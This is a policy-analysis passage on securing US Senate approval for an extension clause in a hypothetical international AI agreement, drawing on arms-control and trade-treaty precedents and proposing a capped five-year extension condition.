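Asking for advance approval gives opponents another argument, that a five-year agreement could last forever. They can cite the grains convention as evidence. Its first term was three years, but its members have repeatedly extended it, and it will have been in force for 32 years by 30 June 2027, its current expiry date according to the United Nations' *Prorogation de la Convention jusqu’au 30 juin 2027* (2025). Senators who thought they were voting for a temporary response to fast-moving technology might therefore refuse to approve Article 12.

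The record of arms control suggests that including an extension clause usually loses few votes. The Senate unanimously approved the Moscow Treaty, which had an uncapped extension clause, and it also approved New START, which allowed a single five-year extension. Senator Mike Enzi of Wyoming voted against New START and listed his objections in the Congressional Record without mentioning extension. He thought the debate was too rushed, and he worried about missile bases, Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and verification.

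This evidence is limited because those treaties restricted weapons that governments owned. An AI agreement would restrict companies, which can lobby against it and would want to know when the restrictions end.

Governments also have to weigh the benefit of avoiding later votes against the risk of losing the first one. If Article 12 loses the treaty three Senate votes in 2028 but the treaty still passes, the president can extend it in 2033 without the 67 votes an extension would otherwise need. But if losing those three votes defeats the treaty, there will be no agreement to extend. The administration should therefore ask for the full power to extend only if it has votes to spare, and decide beforehand what it would accept instead.

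Consultation, which Congress required for the North American trade agreement, is the smallest concession because legislators get a hearing while the president keeps control. Brookings' *USMCA review reviewed* argues that the possibility of expiry mainly gives the three countries an incentive to hold their reviews. Consultation may not satisfy a sceptical senator, because a president can listen to objections and extend the agreement anyway.

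A cap on the total length would reassure legislators more. If extensions under Article 12 could not exceed ten years in total, the agreement would end by 31 December 2043. But the parties would then need a new agreement to keep the limits, even if all four legislatures supported them.

The most promising compromise is one free extension followed by a vote. The Senate could write it as a condition:

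> The President may agree to extensions under Article 12 that total no more than five years. The United States may agree to any further extension only under a treaty or an act of Congress.

The first sentence refers to a total because a right to one extension would encourage governments to take all five years at once. With a total, the council could extend for two years in 2033 and still have three left. The second sentence lets Congress decide by statute, so 34 senators could not block a later extension on their own. In 1988, the Senate accepted a similar choice between a treaty and a statute for changes to the agreed interpretation of the treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

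This compromise suits the AI example better than an unlimited power to extend. It lets the agreement run for up to ten years before legislators vote again, by which time they would have seen how it worked. It also gives American negotiators an advantage, because they could tell the other parties that Congress would reject a further extension without concessions. China, Britain and the EU might demand votes of their own in return, so a second extension would need more approvals.

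If the council extended the agreement by all five years in 2033, the agreement would expire on 31 December 2038. The parties should then settle the terms of any further extension by early 2038, so that Congress has most of the year to vote.
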